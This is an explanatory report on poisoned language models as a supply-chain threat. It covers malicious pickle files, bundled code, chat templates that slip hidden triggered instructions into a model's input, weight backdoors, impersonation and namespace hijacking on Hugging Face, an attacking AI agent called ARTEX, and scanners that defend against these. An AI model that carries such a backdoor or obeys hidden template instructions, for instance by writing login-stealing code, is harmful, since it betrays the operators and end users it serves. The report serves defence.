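# Poisoned language models as a security risk to their users

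## What a poisoned model is and what it can reach

A poisoned model is a language model that someone has tampered with so that it works against its users. The attacker can alter the model's files, its training data, or its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output). Some poisoned models carry ordinary malware that runs as soon as a person opens the file. Others work normally for months and misbehave only when a certain word, date or topic appears in a request. Both kinds are supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through something they get from a supplier they trust.

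A great many language models are free to download, though many people know only hosted models, which run on a company's servers and are used over the internet. Anyone can publish a model on a model hub, a public site for sharing them. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, put the number of models on Hugging Face, the largest hub, at more than two million.

Suppose a small company that makes hotel booking software wants an AI coding assistant but does not want to send its source code to an outside provider. It decides to run a coding model from a hub on a machine in its office. The full model is too big for that machine, so the company downloads a quantized copy, whose weights somebody has stored at lower precision to save memory. Seven billion weights take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits. To run the copy, the company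 installs a runtime, a program such as llama.cpp or Ollama that loads and runs models. It then connects the model to its code, a command line and the keys to its cloud account, so that the assistant can fix a bug, run the tests and deploy the result. The safety of this setup depends partly on files that nobody at the company has read.

### What a download contains

A model download is often a folder of several files. One repository that a user uploaded to Hugging Face includes weights split across three files, a 76-line settings file, several tokenizer files, a 331-line chat template, a licence and a description page.

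Weights make up nearly all of a model's file size. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.2-3B Files*, a listing for one older model, shows two weight files of 4.6 and 1.4 gigabytes and a settings file of 838 bytes. A person can read the settings in a minute but can't understand the weights by reading them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, calls models "binary black boxes" in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* and warns that inspecting a model's file offers little assurance about what the model will do.

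The settings file describes the model's structure, such as how many layers it has and how large its vocabulary is. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that the loading program first builds this structure with random numbers, then replaces them with the learned weights. Without the settings, a model often fails to start, however good its weights are, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words, and turns the model's numbers back into text.

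Few people who use a language model have heard of its chat template, the small script that turns a conversation into one long sequence of tokens. The model needs this because it only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* points out. The template takes a list of messages, each labeled as system (standing instructions), user or assistant, and adds markers that show where each message begins and whose it is. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B expect different markers even though they come from the same base model, and the wrong ones make their answers much worse. Each model therefore needs the right template, which is usually distributed with it and runs every time anyone sends the model a message.

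Some downloads include Python code as well. Hugging Face's loading library already has the code for common designs, but a model with an unusual design comes with its own, which the library will run if the person loading the model turns on an option named `trust_remote_code`. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still tells people to be careful when using this option. It suggests loading one exact revision, so that later changes to the code are not loaded. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026) describes separate runtimes that avoid this code entirely by taking only the data files from the hub and using their own loader for each design on a fixed list.

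The format of the weights matters too. Developers traditionally saved them with pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file. Hugging Face's library now loads safetensors, which stores only the weights and a description of them, by default whenever a repository offers it. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes GGUF, a format used on personal machines, as a single file containing both metadata and weights. That metadata usually includes the chat template. The booking company's download is a GGUF file, so the settings, tokenizer and template script arrive in one package of a few gigabytes, with no separate template file to inspect.

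### From the training data to the hotel

The company sees one file on one web page, but a series of people and programs produced that file, and another series will use it or what is built from it. The word "user" means somebody different at each step.

| Step | What happens there | Who the user is |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | People write the web pages, code and datasets that a model will learn from | The developer, who cannot check all of it |
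| Developer | Trains the model and releases the weights | Anyone who builds on the release |
| Model hub | Stores the files and offers them to the public | Anyone who downloads them |
| Re-publisher | Quantizes, converts or retrains the model and uploads the new copy | Anyone who takes the copy instead of the original |
| Runtime | Loads the files and runs the model | The booking company, as operator |
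| Application | Connects the model to a chat window, a code editor or tools | The company's programmers |
| Finished product | Contains whatever the model wrote | The hotels, which may not know that there is a model |

A poisoned model can harm anyone who trains or uses it after the tampering. If the attacker republishes an altered copy of a model, the developer's release is still clean and only people who took the copy are affected. If the attacker tampered with the training data, the developer is a victim too.

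Outsiders tend not to know about the re-publisher's role. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) note in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that model developers typically release full-precision weights, while the quantized files people run come largely from members of the community. In April 2026 they counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories. GGUF made up roughly 89.5% of the quantized releases there. People go by download counts because these copies mostly lack provenance, a verifiable record of who made a model, from what, and whether it has changed since.

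Nguyen and colleagues traced one real model, a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, along much of this chain. A public database of scan results had flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. The researchers found the model's name in 594 places across 449 code repositories. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, some of which kept the risky format, and 82 public applications on Hugging Face were running it. Five repositories included it in software images ready for production use.

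That model was one of 16,977 flagged in the same database. Of these, 3,757 (22.1%) appeared in at least one open-source project. A scanner's flag does not prove that a model is malicious, and a model's name in a piece of code does not prove that anyone runs it. However, Nguyen and colleagues could search only public code, so the count excludes companies' private use. The figures are best taken as a measure of how widely a malicious file could spread.

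### Where the harm can sit

Malicious code in a model's files is ordinary malware. It runs when the model loads, with the permissions of whoever opened the file, even if nobody ever prompts the model. Pickle files and bundled Python code are the obvious places for it.

Malicious instructions in the chat template take effect later, when the model is in use. The template already adds text around every message, so an attacker can make it add a hidden instruction, which the model treats much like one from the company itself. The weights are unchanged from the developer's release, so comparing them with a clean copy would show no difference. A download that contains either malware or hidden instructions is a malicious model file, regardless of what the model learned in training.

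Behaviour in the weights is harder to picture because no line of code or text spells it out. A backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a word, topic, date or situation, and then does what the attacker chose. An attacker can create the backdoor by poisoning the training data or, as OWASP notes, by editing the weights directly. The backdoor can also come in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people add to an existing model to change its behaviour, so a company can compromise a sound model by downloading and adding one.

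Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If a coding model receives 200 triggered requests and writes the attacker's flaw into its code for 160 of them, the rate is 80%. The attacker also needs the model to do well on inputs without the trigger, because people delete a model that is visibly bad.

The clean-up depends on where the attack is hidden. Replacing a malicious template with the developer's own removes the hidden orders, while removing a backdoor normally means discarding the weights. Once malware has run, deleting the model does not help much, because the code has already had free access to the machine and may have copied itself elsewhere. In all three cases, the company also has to investigate what happened while the model was in use.

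### Prompt injection, accidental flaws and service bugs

Prompt injection, which is easy to confuse with poisoning, leaves the model itself unchanged. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The hostile text may come from the user or from a web page or document that the model reads. The effect often ends with the session, although *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that corrupts a system's long-term memory and influences it weeks later. A poisoned model is compromised before it receives any input from the user, and restarting it does not remove the poisoning.

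The malicious chat template is hard to classify. Like prompt injection, it slips instructions into the model's input, but these instructions come with the download and return every time the model starts. Fogel and colleagues stress that filters on incoming messages never check the text that the template adds. That seems a good reason to class the template with poisoned models. An attacker can also combine prompt injection with a poisoned model, for instance by putting a backdoor's trigger on a web page that the model reads.

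OWASP's latest list of the ten main risks for LLM applications (2026) has separate entries for prompt injection, supply-chain risks, and data and model poisoning. Prompt injection ranks first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. A poisoned model can belong under either of the other two.

A vulnerable dependency is a piece of outside software that a program needs in order to run and that contains an accidental security flaw. For example, llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs run GGUF models, once had a serious flaw. It processed chat templates without isolating them from the rest of the machine, so a template could run any code. Patching fixes that kind of flaw, but a malicious template can still give the model hidden instructions on a fully patched system. Attackers do sometimes plant malware in a dependency on purpose. OWASP cites a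 compromised dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but that supply-chain attack did not involve a poisoned model.

A bug in the software around a hosted model can expose one customer's data to another even when the model itself works correctly, as happened with ChatGPT in March 2023.

### What the company has put within reach

Security specialists sort damage by which of three properties it destroys. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, integrity means that nobody changes it without permission, and availability means that it works when people need it. According to an OECD summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks on AI systems in nearly the same way, with privacy in place of confidentiality.

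A model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a file or connect to a network. The booking company has made it into an agent, a model connected to tools that it can use by itself. To use a tool, the agent writes a tool call, a structured request such as "open this file" or "run these tests", and the surrounding program carries it out. Chu lists web browsers, code interpreters, file systems and payment services among the tools that agents use, and argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more targets.

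With the access that the company has granted, a poisoned model could reach:

- the source code, which it can read in full and also change, for example by weakening one check in the login routine;
- the cloud keys, and through them the hotels' guest records, the servers and the bill, as far as the keys' permissions go;
- other secrets on the same machine, such as passwords in settings files or a programmer's access to company e-mail;
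- the choice of dependencies, since an agent that may install software can install a malicious package;
- the tests and the release process, which is the way to the hotels' own computers;
- the backups, if the same keys can delete them.

How much of this an attacker can reach depends on where the malicious content is. Malware in the model's files doesn't need the agent and can reach anything that the account that opened the file can reach, including the internet, even if the company only wanted to try the model for an afternoon. A malicious template or a backdoor has to work through the model's output, either through tool calls or through people who believe what they read. If the company removed the tools and kept only a chat window, a backdoored model could still suggest code with a security flaw, but a programmer would have to paste it in and might notice the flaw.

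Fogel and colleagues describe a developer in almost this position, who downloads a quantized coding assistant from a public hub. Someone has altered the assistant's chat template so that when an ordinary phrase appears in a task description, the model adds login-stealing code to the application it is building. At the booking company, the stolen logins would belong to hotel staff, who had no part in choosing the model.

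## How a poisoned model reaches its users

The booking company chose its model from a web page that showed a publisher's name, a description and a download count. An attacker can get a poisoned model onto the company's machine by faking such a page or by tampering with the model file on a genuine one. An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't need to do either, because the developer unknowingly releases the poisoned model.

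### Fake pages for real models

Impersonation is the cheapest method, since it takes only a free account and a model that people are looking for. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a downloadable model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May an impostor page, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The security company HiddenLayer exposed the page and describes the case in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

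The impostor had copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. But the impostor gave different instructions, telling visitors to download the whole repository and run a script supplied with it. The script was `start.bat` on Windows and a Python file, `loader.py`, on Linux or macOS.

The script began with decoy code that set up a dummy model and printed fake training output. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without opening a window. Because the command was stored outside Hugging Face, the attacker could switch malware without changing the repository, and someone who inspected the repository would not have found the final program. That program was an infostealer, malware that collects secrets and sends them to the attacker. It stole browser passwords, session cookies, Discord accounts,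 cryptocurrency wallets and remote-login keys, and it took screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows and failed silently on other systems.

The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes after less than 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the page, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. There is less evidence that the downloads were inflated, but even an accurate count would not show how many people were harmed, because the files did no harm until someone ran the script on a Windows machine. HiddenLayer does not say how many people did.

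Hugging Face removed the page after HiddenLayer reported it. Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April. These contained nearly the same loader, which fetched its command from the same address. The attackers had therefore been active for almost two weeks. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password, key and token stored on it. Stolen session cookies can let an attacker into an account without the password or the second login step.

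The publisher's name was the best clue on the page, because an attacker can copy a description and fake popularity. The victims did not notice the name or did not know the correct one. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign of November 2026 in which accounts gave one another some 340,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That campaign advertised game cheats, but the same method works for models. Safetensors, a safe file format, would not have helped the victims, because it protects people who load weights and they ran a program.

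In PoisonGPT (2023), an early demonstration of impersonation, Mithril Security edited an open model and uploaded it under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of the real publisher, EleutherAI. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon but otherwise performed almost like the original.

Some fakes do not contain a model. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports a wave of counterfeits on Hugging Face, and one of the most popular had no neural network. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) describes the ARTEX case of November 2026, in which a new account published a fake Llama model whose files were a credential stealer. A victim who tries to use such a download will soon notice that it does not work, but the malware will already have run.

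### Stolen accounts and abandoned names

Publishers usually upload files with an access token, a long string that serves as a password for programs. Anyone who gets a token with write permission can replace the files in the publisher's repositories. The page keeps its name, history and popularity, so users can't detect the replacement by checking the publisher.

Programmers leak tokens when they leave them in public code. In December 2023 the security company Lasso reported finding more than 1,500 working Hugging Face tokens in such code, some with permission to change well-known models. Attackers also get tokens from infostealers. The security company KELA traced at least 347 million stolen credentials to infostealers on about 3.9 million machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If someone who ran the fake Privacy Filter also published models, the attacker may have become able to poison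 those as well.

An attacker can also target the software that a publisher distributes alongside its models. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on YOLO, a widely used family of image-recognition models. The attackers compromised the code that downloads and loads the models so that it ran crypto-mining malware before any model loaded.

Sometimes a publisher's own staff unknowingly give an outsider access to its models. Prompt Risk DB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case in which a researcher registered an organisation on Hugging Face under a company's name, which the company had not claimed. Employees found the account, took it for the official one, joined it and uploaded private models. As owner of the account, the researcher could read and change all of them.

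An attacker can also take over a name that a publisher has given up. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, as in openai/privacy-filter, and many programs fetch models by that name alone. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, showed that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the author's name and upload a different model under the old title.

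If the author deletes the account, programs that fetch its models start to fail, which gives their owners a chance to find out why. A transfer gives no such warning, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones. Suppose a firm buys a smaller one, moves the smaller firm's models to its own account and closes the old account. Customers' programs keep working, so nobody updates them. If an attacker then registers the old account name and uploads models with the old titles, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's files.

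Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both offer Hugging Face models in their catalogues. They found models on each platform whose publishers' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that opened a remote connection, and deployed it through the platform. On Vertex AI they reached a container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Azure they gained the permissions of the endpoint that ran the model, which they describe as a first foothold in the customer's environment. They removed the malicious code afterwards.

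Google's catalogue put a green tick beside models that it had verified. The tick meant that Google had confirmed the model would deploy on Vertex AI, but it didn't show who controlled the model's name. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans every day for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. This fixes the problem in Google's catalogue, but Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim, and wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

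This kind of attack is older than language models. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the software company Sonatype calls it "repo-jacking by another name". He notes that some other software platforms put a placeholder package under a vacated name. Users can avoid the attack by requesting an exact revision of a model as well as its name, because the attacker's upload will have a different revision number.

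### Services that convert, merge and re-publish

To help publishers move from pickle to safetensors, a safer format, Hugging Face offered a service that converted a model's weights and then used a bot to propose the new file to the repository's owner. The converter had to open the old pickle file first, so any code hidden inside could run.

In February 2024 researchers at HiddenLayer showed that a specially made model could take control of Hugging Face's safetensors conversion service and steal its bot's token. An attacker needed only a file that the service would accept, and could then use the token to propose altered files to other people's repositories in the bot's name. The owner's review fails to stop this attack because nobody can check weights by reading them. An owner is likely to judge a proposed conversion by its sender, which in this case was Hugging Face's own bot. The altered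 file could still be a valid safetensors file, since the format keeps code out but does not guarantee that the weights match the developer's.

A poisoned model can also reach users through merging. People combine the weights of two or more models into one, often without further training, hoping to get the strengths of each. An attacker needs to get only one poisoned model into the merge. If the publisher lists the source models vaguely or not at all, users cannot trace strange behaviour to the model it came from.

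Cloud catalogues add another step between a model's publisher and its users. Saraf and Balassiano point out that Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, offers thousands of models that originated on Hugging Face, several of them under names that an attacker could re-register. A company that never downloads anything from a public hub may still receive a hub model through its cloud provider.

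### Quantized copies and adapters made by strangers

Volunteers make most quantized copies, like the one the booking company downloaded, so an unfamiliar publisher raises no suspicion. Comparing names could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, but it does not help here because the uploader does not pretend to be the developer. The attacker needs only a popular model that many people cannot run at full size.

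Comparing the copy with the original does not help much either, because quantization changes nearly every number in the weights, even in a copy that nobody has poisoned. A user could repeat the conversion from the developer's release and check whether the results match, but a user who can do that has little need for the stranger's copy.

Five of the six anthfu repositories had GGUF in their names. One offered an "uncensored" model, which someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Developers rarely publish such versions themselves, so people who want one usually have to get it from a stranger. In November 2026 researchers found five more malicious GGUF models of this kind on Hugging Face, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that an update activated the attack in two of them only after people had begun downloading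 them. Because owners can replace files after uploading them, a scan on the day of upload gives little assurance that a later download is safe.

Anyone who uses an adapter has to decide whether to trust both the base model and the adapter. A program loads each under its own name, often from different publishers. Nguyen and colleagues found code that stores both names as ordinary variables and loads the two in turn. The base model may be a well-known release that thousands of people have examined, while the adapter comes from an account with few followers. Both shape the output, so a user who checks only the base model can miss a poisoned adapter.

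### A breach of the hub itself

An attacker who could write to the hub's own storage could replace a model file without needing a fake page or a publisher's stolen token. The user would visit the right address and see the right name but download the poisoned file. The user could detect the change by comparing the file's fingerprint with one recorded earlier, or by checking for a valid signature from the developer.

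In July 2026 an intruder gained access to a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are applications that run on the hub. It made a firmer statement about its container images and published packages, which it checked and declared clean. It was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data, and it advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

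### How one model's flaw passes to others

Few people train a language model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one (train it a little further on their own examples), convert it, or merge it with another, then publish the result for others to build on. Whether a flaw survives these steps depends on where it is.

A quantized copy has nearly the same weights as its parent, so it can inherit a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and often changes them only slightly, so the backdoor may remain. A malicious chat template is passed on even more simply, because people who fine-tune or convert a model usually save its tokenizer files with the new weights, and the template is copied with those files unless somebody replaces it.

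Malware in a pickle file is less likely to spread through derived models. It runs when someone opens the file to fine-tune the model, so that person becomes the victim. When they save the fine-tuned model, the software normally writes a new weights file without the malicious code. The new file may still use the pickle format, though, so the next person to alter it could add malicious code. Malicious operations built into a model's structure are more likely to carry over, because a derived model reuses that structure.

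In an October 2026 study, Nguyen and colleagues also counted such relationships among 16,977 flagged models. The security company Protect AI scans models on Hugging Face, and its database listed that many flagged models by January 2026. The flags covered code that runs when a model file is opened, unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, and backdoors built into the model's structure. The researchers searched GitHub for the exact name of every flagged model. On Hugging Face, they followed the tags publishers use to declare a parent model and looked for Spaces that referred to a flagged model.

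| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 Spaces |

The code total somewhat overstates real use, because the name that appeared most often, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated testing. But the researchers could count a derived model only if its publisher had declared the parent model, and they regard their figures as a lower bound.

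The evidence that derived models inherit the problem from their parents is modest. Of the 419 derived models, 43 (about 10%) were flagged themselves. Of the 3,765 flagged models that declared a parent, only 57 had a flagged parent, so most did not get their problem from a flagged parent, as far as the tags show. Even when parent and child are both flagged, the reason may be only that both use pickle.

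People had fine-tuned 24 models from the sentiment classifier, and only four of these had moved to safetensors. Protect AI's scanner had not examined most of the 24, though several of those it had examined triggered warnings. Together, the 24 models had 11,925 downloads. A scanner had flagged the original classifier, but that warning does not appear on the pages of the models fine-tuned from it, so a person who found one of them there would not see it.

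Nguyen and colleagues also studied how programmers use flagged models. They analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, and traced each model's name from the line where it appears to the function that loads it. The recurring code patterns included many checks, such as whether a copy was already on the disk, but none that verified who had made the model or whether the file had changed.

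The researchers then compared how each program loaded a model with the specific flaw in that model, and found 553 places where the loading method exposed the program to the flaw. In 533 of these, the danger was code that runs when the file opens. About half of the 533 used loading functions that offer no protection against such code. In the other 261, protection was available, but the programmer had left it out or switched it off.

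Tools for ordinary software packages warn programmers when a dependency has a known flaw, and can refuse a package whose contents have changed. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, so a program can keep loading a flagged model without the program's owner knowing it was flagged.

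## Malware and hidden instructions in a model's files

Most of the exposed programs that Nguyen and colleagues found were at risk from code that runs when a model file opens. An attacker can write such code without knowing anything about language models. Hidden instructions in a chat template, however, work only if the model carries them out.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

It is natural to picture a weights file as a long table of numbers. A pickle file is really a list of small instructions that Python follows to rebuild whatever somebody saved. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe the part of Python that does this as a virtual machine, a program that works through the instructions one at a time. With an honest model, loading goes roughly like this:

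1. Python reads the name of a function from the file, such as one that turns raw bytes into a block of weights, and fetches that function.
2. It reads the function's inputs from the file.
3. It calls the function with those inputs.
4. It adds the result to the model it is building and goes on to the next instruction.

A pickle file can name almost any function that Python can reach, including functions that start other programs or open network connections. Python calls the function without checking whether it has anything to do with the model's weights. The attacker's code therefore runs during loading, and if the original instructions are still in the file, the user also gets a working model.

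Pickle files can run malicious code when loaded, and a patch can't prevent this without changing what pickle is for. The format can save nearly any Python object, and rebuilding an object may require calling any function. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, but PyTorch and other popular libraries adopted pickle because it was convenient.

Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 (9.3%). The two teams counted in different ways, but the gap suggests that newer models use pickle less often, while older models that use it are still downloaded heavily. Some of the recent pickle files come from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a well-known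 publisher doesn't guarantee a safe format.

### What the code can reach

At the booking company, the code in a malicious pickle file would run with the permissions of the programmer who opened it. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* lists remote-login keys, cloud credentials, database connection details and tokens for outside services among the likely losses. These secrets are often in ordinary files in known places, so the code doesn't have to guess any passwords. The code can also install a program that starts again after a reboot.

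In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle models on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the hidden code opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The models had apparently been on the hub for more than eight months.

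Karlo Zanki of ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new technique than a real campaign. Researchers at JFrog, another security company, point out that uploads by researchers usually demonstrate a weakness without doing harm, whereas these models gave somebody real access. Anyone who loaded one was exposed, whatever the uploader intended.

Opening such a file can do more harm on a server than on a laptop. Some companies have automated systems that load and test new models, and Pluto Security warns that an attacker who gets into one of these may also reach the systems that release the company's software. Loading the file in a sandbox, or from an account with few permissions, limits what the malicious code can steal.

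### How a settings file can lead to bundled code

A download without any pickle files can still run code. If a model has an unusual design, an entry called `auto_map` in its settings file points to Python files in the same repository. If the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, Hugging Face's library imports those files, which runs their code. This happens before the library reads any weights, so the format of the weights makes no difference.

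In the ARTEX case, an attacker used this route and several others at once. JFrog described the case in *The Agent That Robbed Itself* (2026), which ThreatRoundup summarises. On 24 November 2026 a new account uploaded a fake model named llama-3.2-1b-tuned. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, had built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

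The settings file pointed to malicious Python files, and two pickle files contained the same code. The chat template also tried to escape the template engine and run code on the machine. A careful user would have avoided all three attacks. Leaving `trust_remote_code` off stops the bundled Python from running, PyTorch 2.6 and later blocks the pickle files by default, and Hugging Face's library renders templates in a sandbox. But the attacker needed only one attack to work, and some servers render templates without a sandbox.

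Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had made it. It collected the machine's credentials and posted them as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. This exposed the agent's API key, database password and task list, which showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. Sending stolen data to Hugging Face helps an attacker because a company that downloads models from the site has to allow some traffic to it.

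Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It had no weights, and its code searched for settings that appear to belong to one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face showed no warning on that model but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no stolen data from anyone else in the places where the code would have put it, which is fairly good evidence that the campaign had no victims.

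### A library flaw that ignored the safe setting

For about six months, an attacker's code could run on some users' computers even with `trust_remote_code` turned off. Hugging Face's Transformers library copied every entry in a downloaded settings file into its own internal settings. One of these, meant for the library's own use, selected the code for attention, the calculation a model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Pluto Security found that an attacker could use this entry to name another repository on the hub, and the library would download Python code from there and run it without a warning.

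The attack worked only if the user had a version of Transformers from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, the optional `kernels` package, and a model whose settings an attacker had altered. Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025, and version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw on 4 March 2026. Many users heard about it only later, through reports such as *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026), published in June.

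OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), which reproduces the public vulnerability record, rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing because the company found the flaw and traced the vulnerable code to version 4.56.0. In either case, updating to 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the affected versions between the two releases. The `kernels` package had only about 1.7 million downloads in that time, which is a better guide to how many installations were at risk. Pluto Security says, however, that the package is most common on machines with powerful graphics processors, which often hold valuable credentials. It cites the fake Privacy Filter as evidence that the threat is real, but that attack did not use this flaw, and its victims had to run a script themselves. Almost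 three months after the fix, the affected versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The safetensors loader reads numbers and has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so an attacker can't use the pickle method. It also rejects a file unless the declared weights fill it exactly. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, notes that this check prevents an attacker from adding a program to the end of the file, which GGUF allows.

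The rest of the repository is as risky as before. Its settings file can still point to bundled Python, and its chat template, stored in a separate file, can still contain hidden instructions. The weights themselves can hold a backdoor or malware. A 2021 study called EvilModel hid a malicious program in the least significant digits of a model's weights. A program stored that way does nothing until other code extracts and runs it.

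Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the original pickle file for older software. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. If the booking company's software loaded the pickle file, the safetensors copy would not protect the company.

### Tools for models that still use pickle

One defence is a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file use only approved functions. PyTorch has had one since 2022 and turned it on by default in version 2.6. Its approved list is short and mostly suits PyTorch's own models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model the loader would reject.

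Makers of other libraries respond by turning the protection off. Flair, a library for processing text, turns it off to load its own models, one of which has more than a million downloads. Someone who follows the instructions for using that model loses the protection without choosing to.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list of approved functions for each kind of model. Before anyone loads a model, it analyses the source code of the model's library to work out what a benign model would need. It records what a file may fetch and the narrower set of things it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle reader then enforces these limits. When a file tries to fetch something that isn't allowed, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. A benign model can therefore still load if nothing uses the missing item.

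The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious and 252 benign models. It stopped all the malicious ones, loaded 79.8% of the benign ones, and added about 2.6% to the running time. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer benign models. Qin and colleagues point out that 36 of the 51 models PickleBall could not load belonged to the YOLO family. The researchers also had to edit some libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. An attacker could still do harm by combining approved functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

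DITTO, by Qin and colleagues, is a scanner that examines a file before anyone loads it and leaves a person to decide whether to load it. It follows the pickle instructions one by one and records what they would do, without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then judges each sensitive step in context, because the same function can rebuild part of a harmless model or be used in an attack. A scanner that checks only function names has to either miss some attacks or raise many false alarms.

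DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in its test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones, averaged over three runs. In a separate test, PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models (25.1%). Hugging Face's scans also labeled 2,998 of 8,859 recent pickle files (about a third) "caution", and people soon learn to ignore a warning that common.

Both teams tested their own tools, mostly on attacks that somebody had already discovered. The samples are also small. Even if the 92 malicious models were typical, a scanner that misses 1% of attacks would have about a 40% chance of catching them all. A false alarm rate of 0.7% would mean about 67 false alarms across the 9,544 recent pickle files that Qin and colleagues found, probably more than the number of real attacks among them. Attackers have got malicious files past scanners before, so a clean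 scan is weaker protection than a format that can't run code.

### How a template adds text the user never sees

A malicious template can do harm without running any code that an operating system would treat as malware. Suppose a programmer at the booking company types "Add a search box to the booking page." The runtime passes this request and the company's standing instructions to the template. A malicious template adds the usual markers but also slips in another standing instruction, such as one to weaken the login check in any code the model writes.

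The programmer's window shows the request and the answer. The extra instruction appears only in the text the model reads, where it has the same markers as the company's own instructions. Developers train models to give priority to instructions marked this way, so the model will usually follow it.

Templates can contain conditions, because honest ones need them, for example to format tool calls differently from ordinary messages. An attacker can use a condition to wait for a trigger. Fogel and colleagues state the rule formally. If *m* is the conversation, *T(m)* the text that the clean template makes from it, *p* the hidden instruction and *t* the trigger, the altered template *T′* works like this:

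- *T′(m)* = *p* followed by *T(m)*, if the user's latest message contains *t*;
- *T′(m)* = *T(m)*, if it does not.

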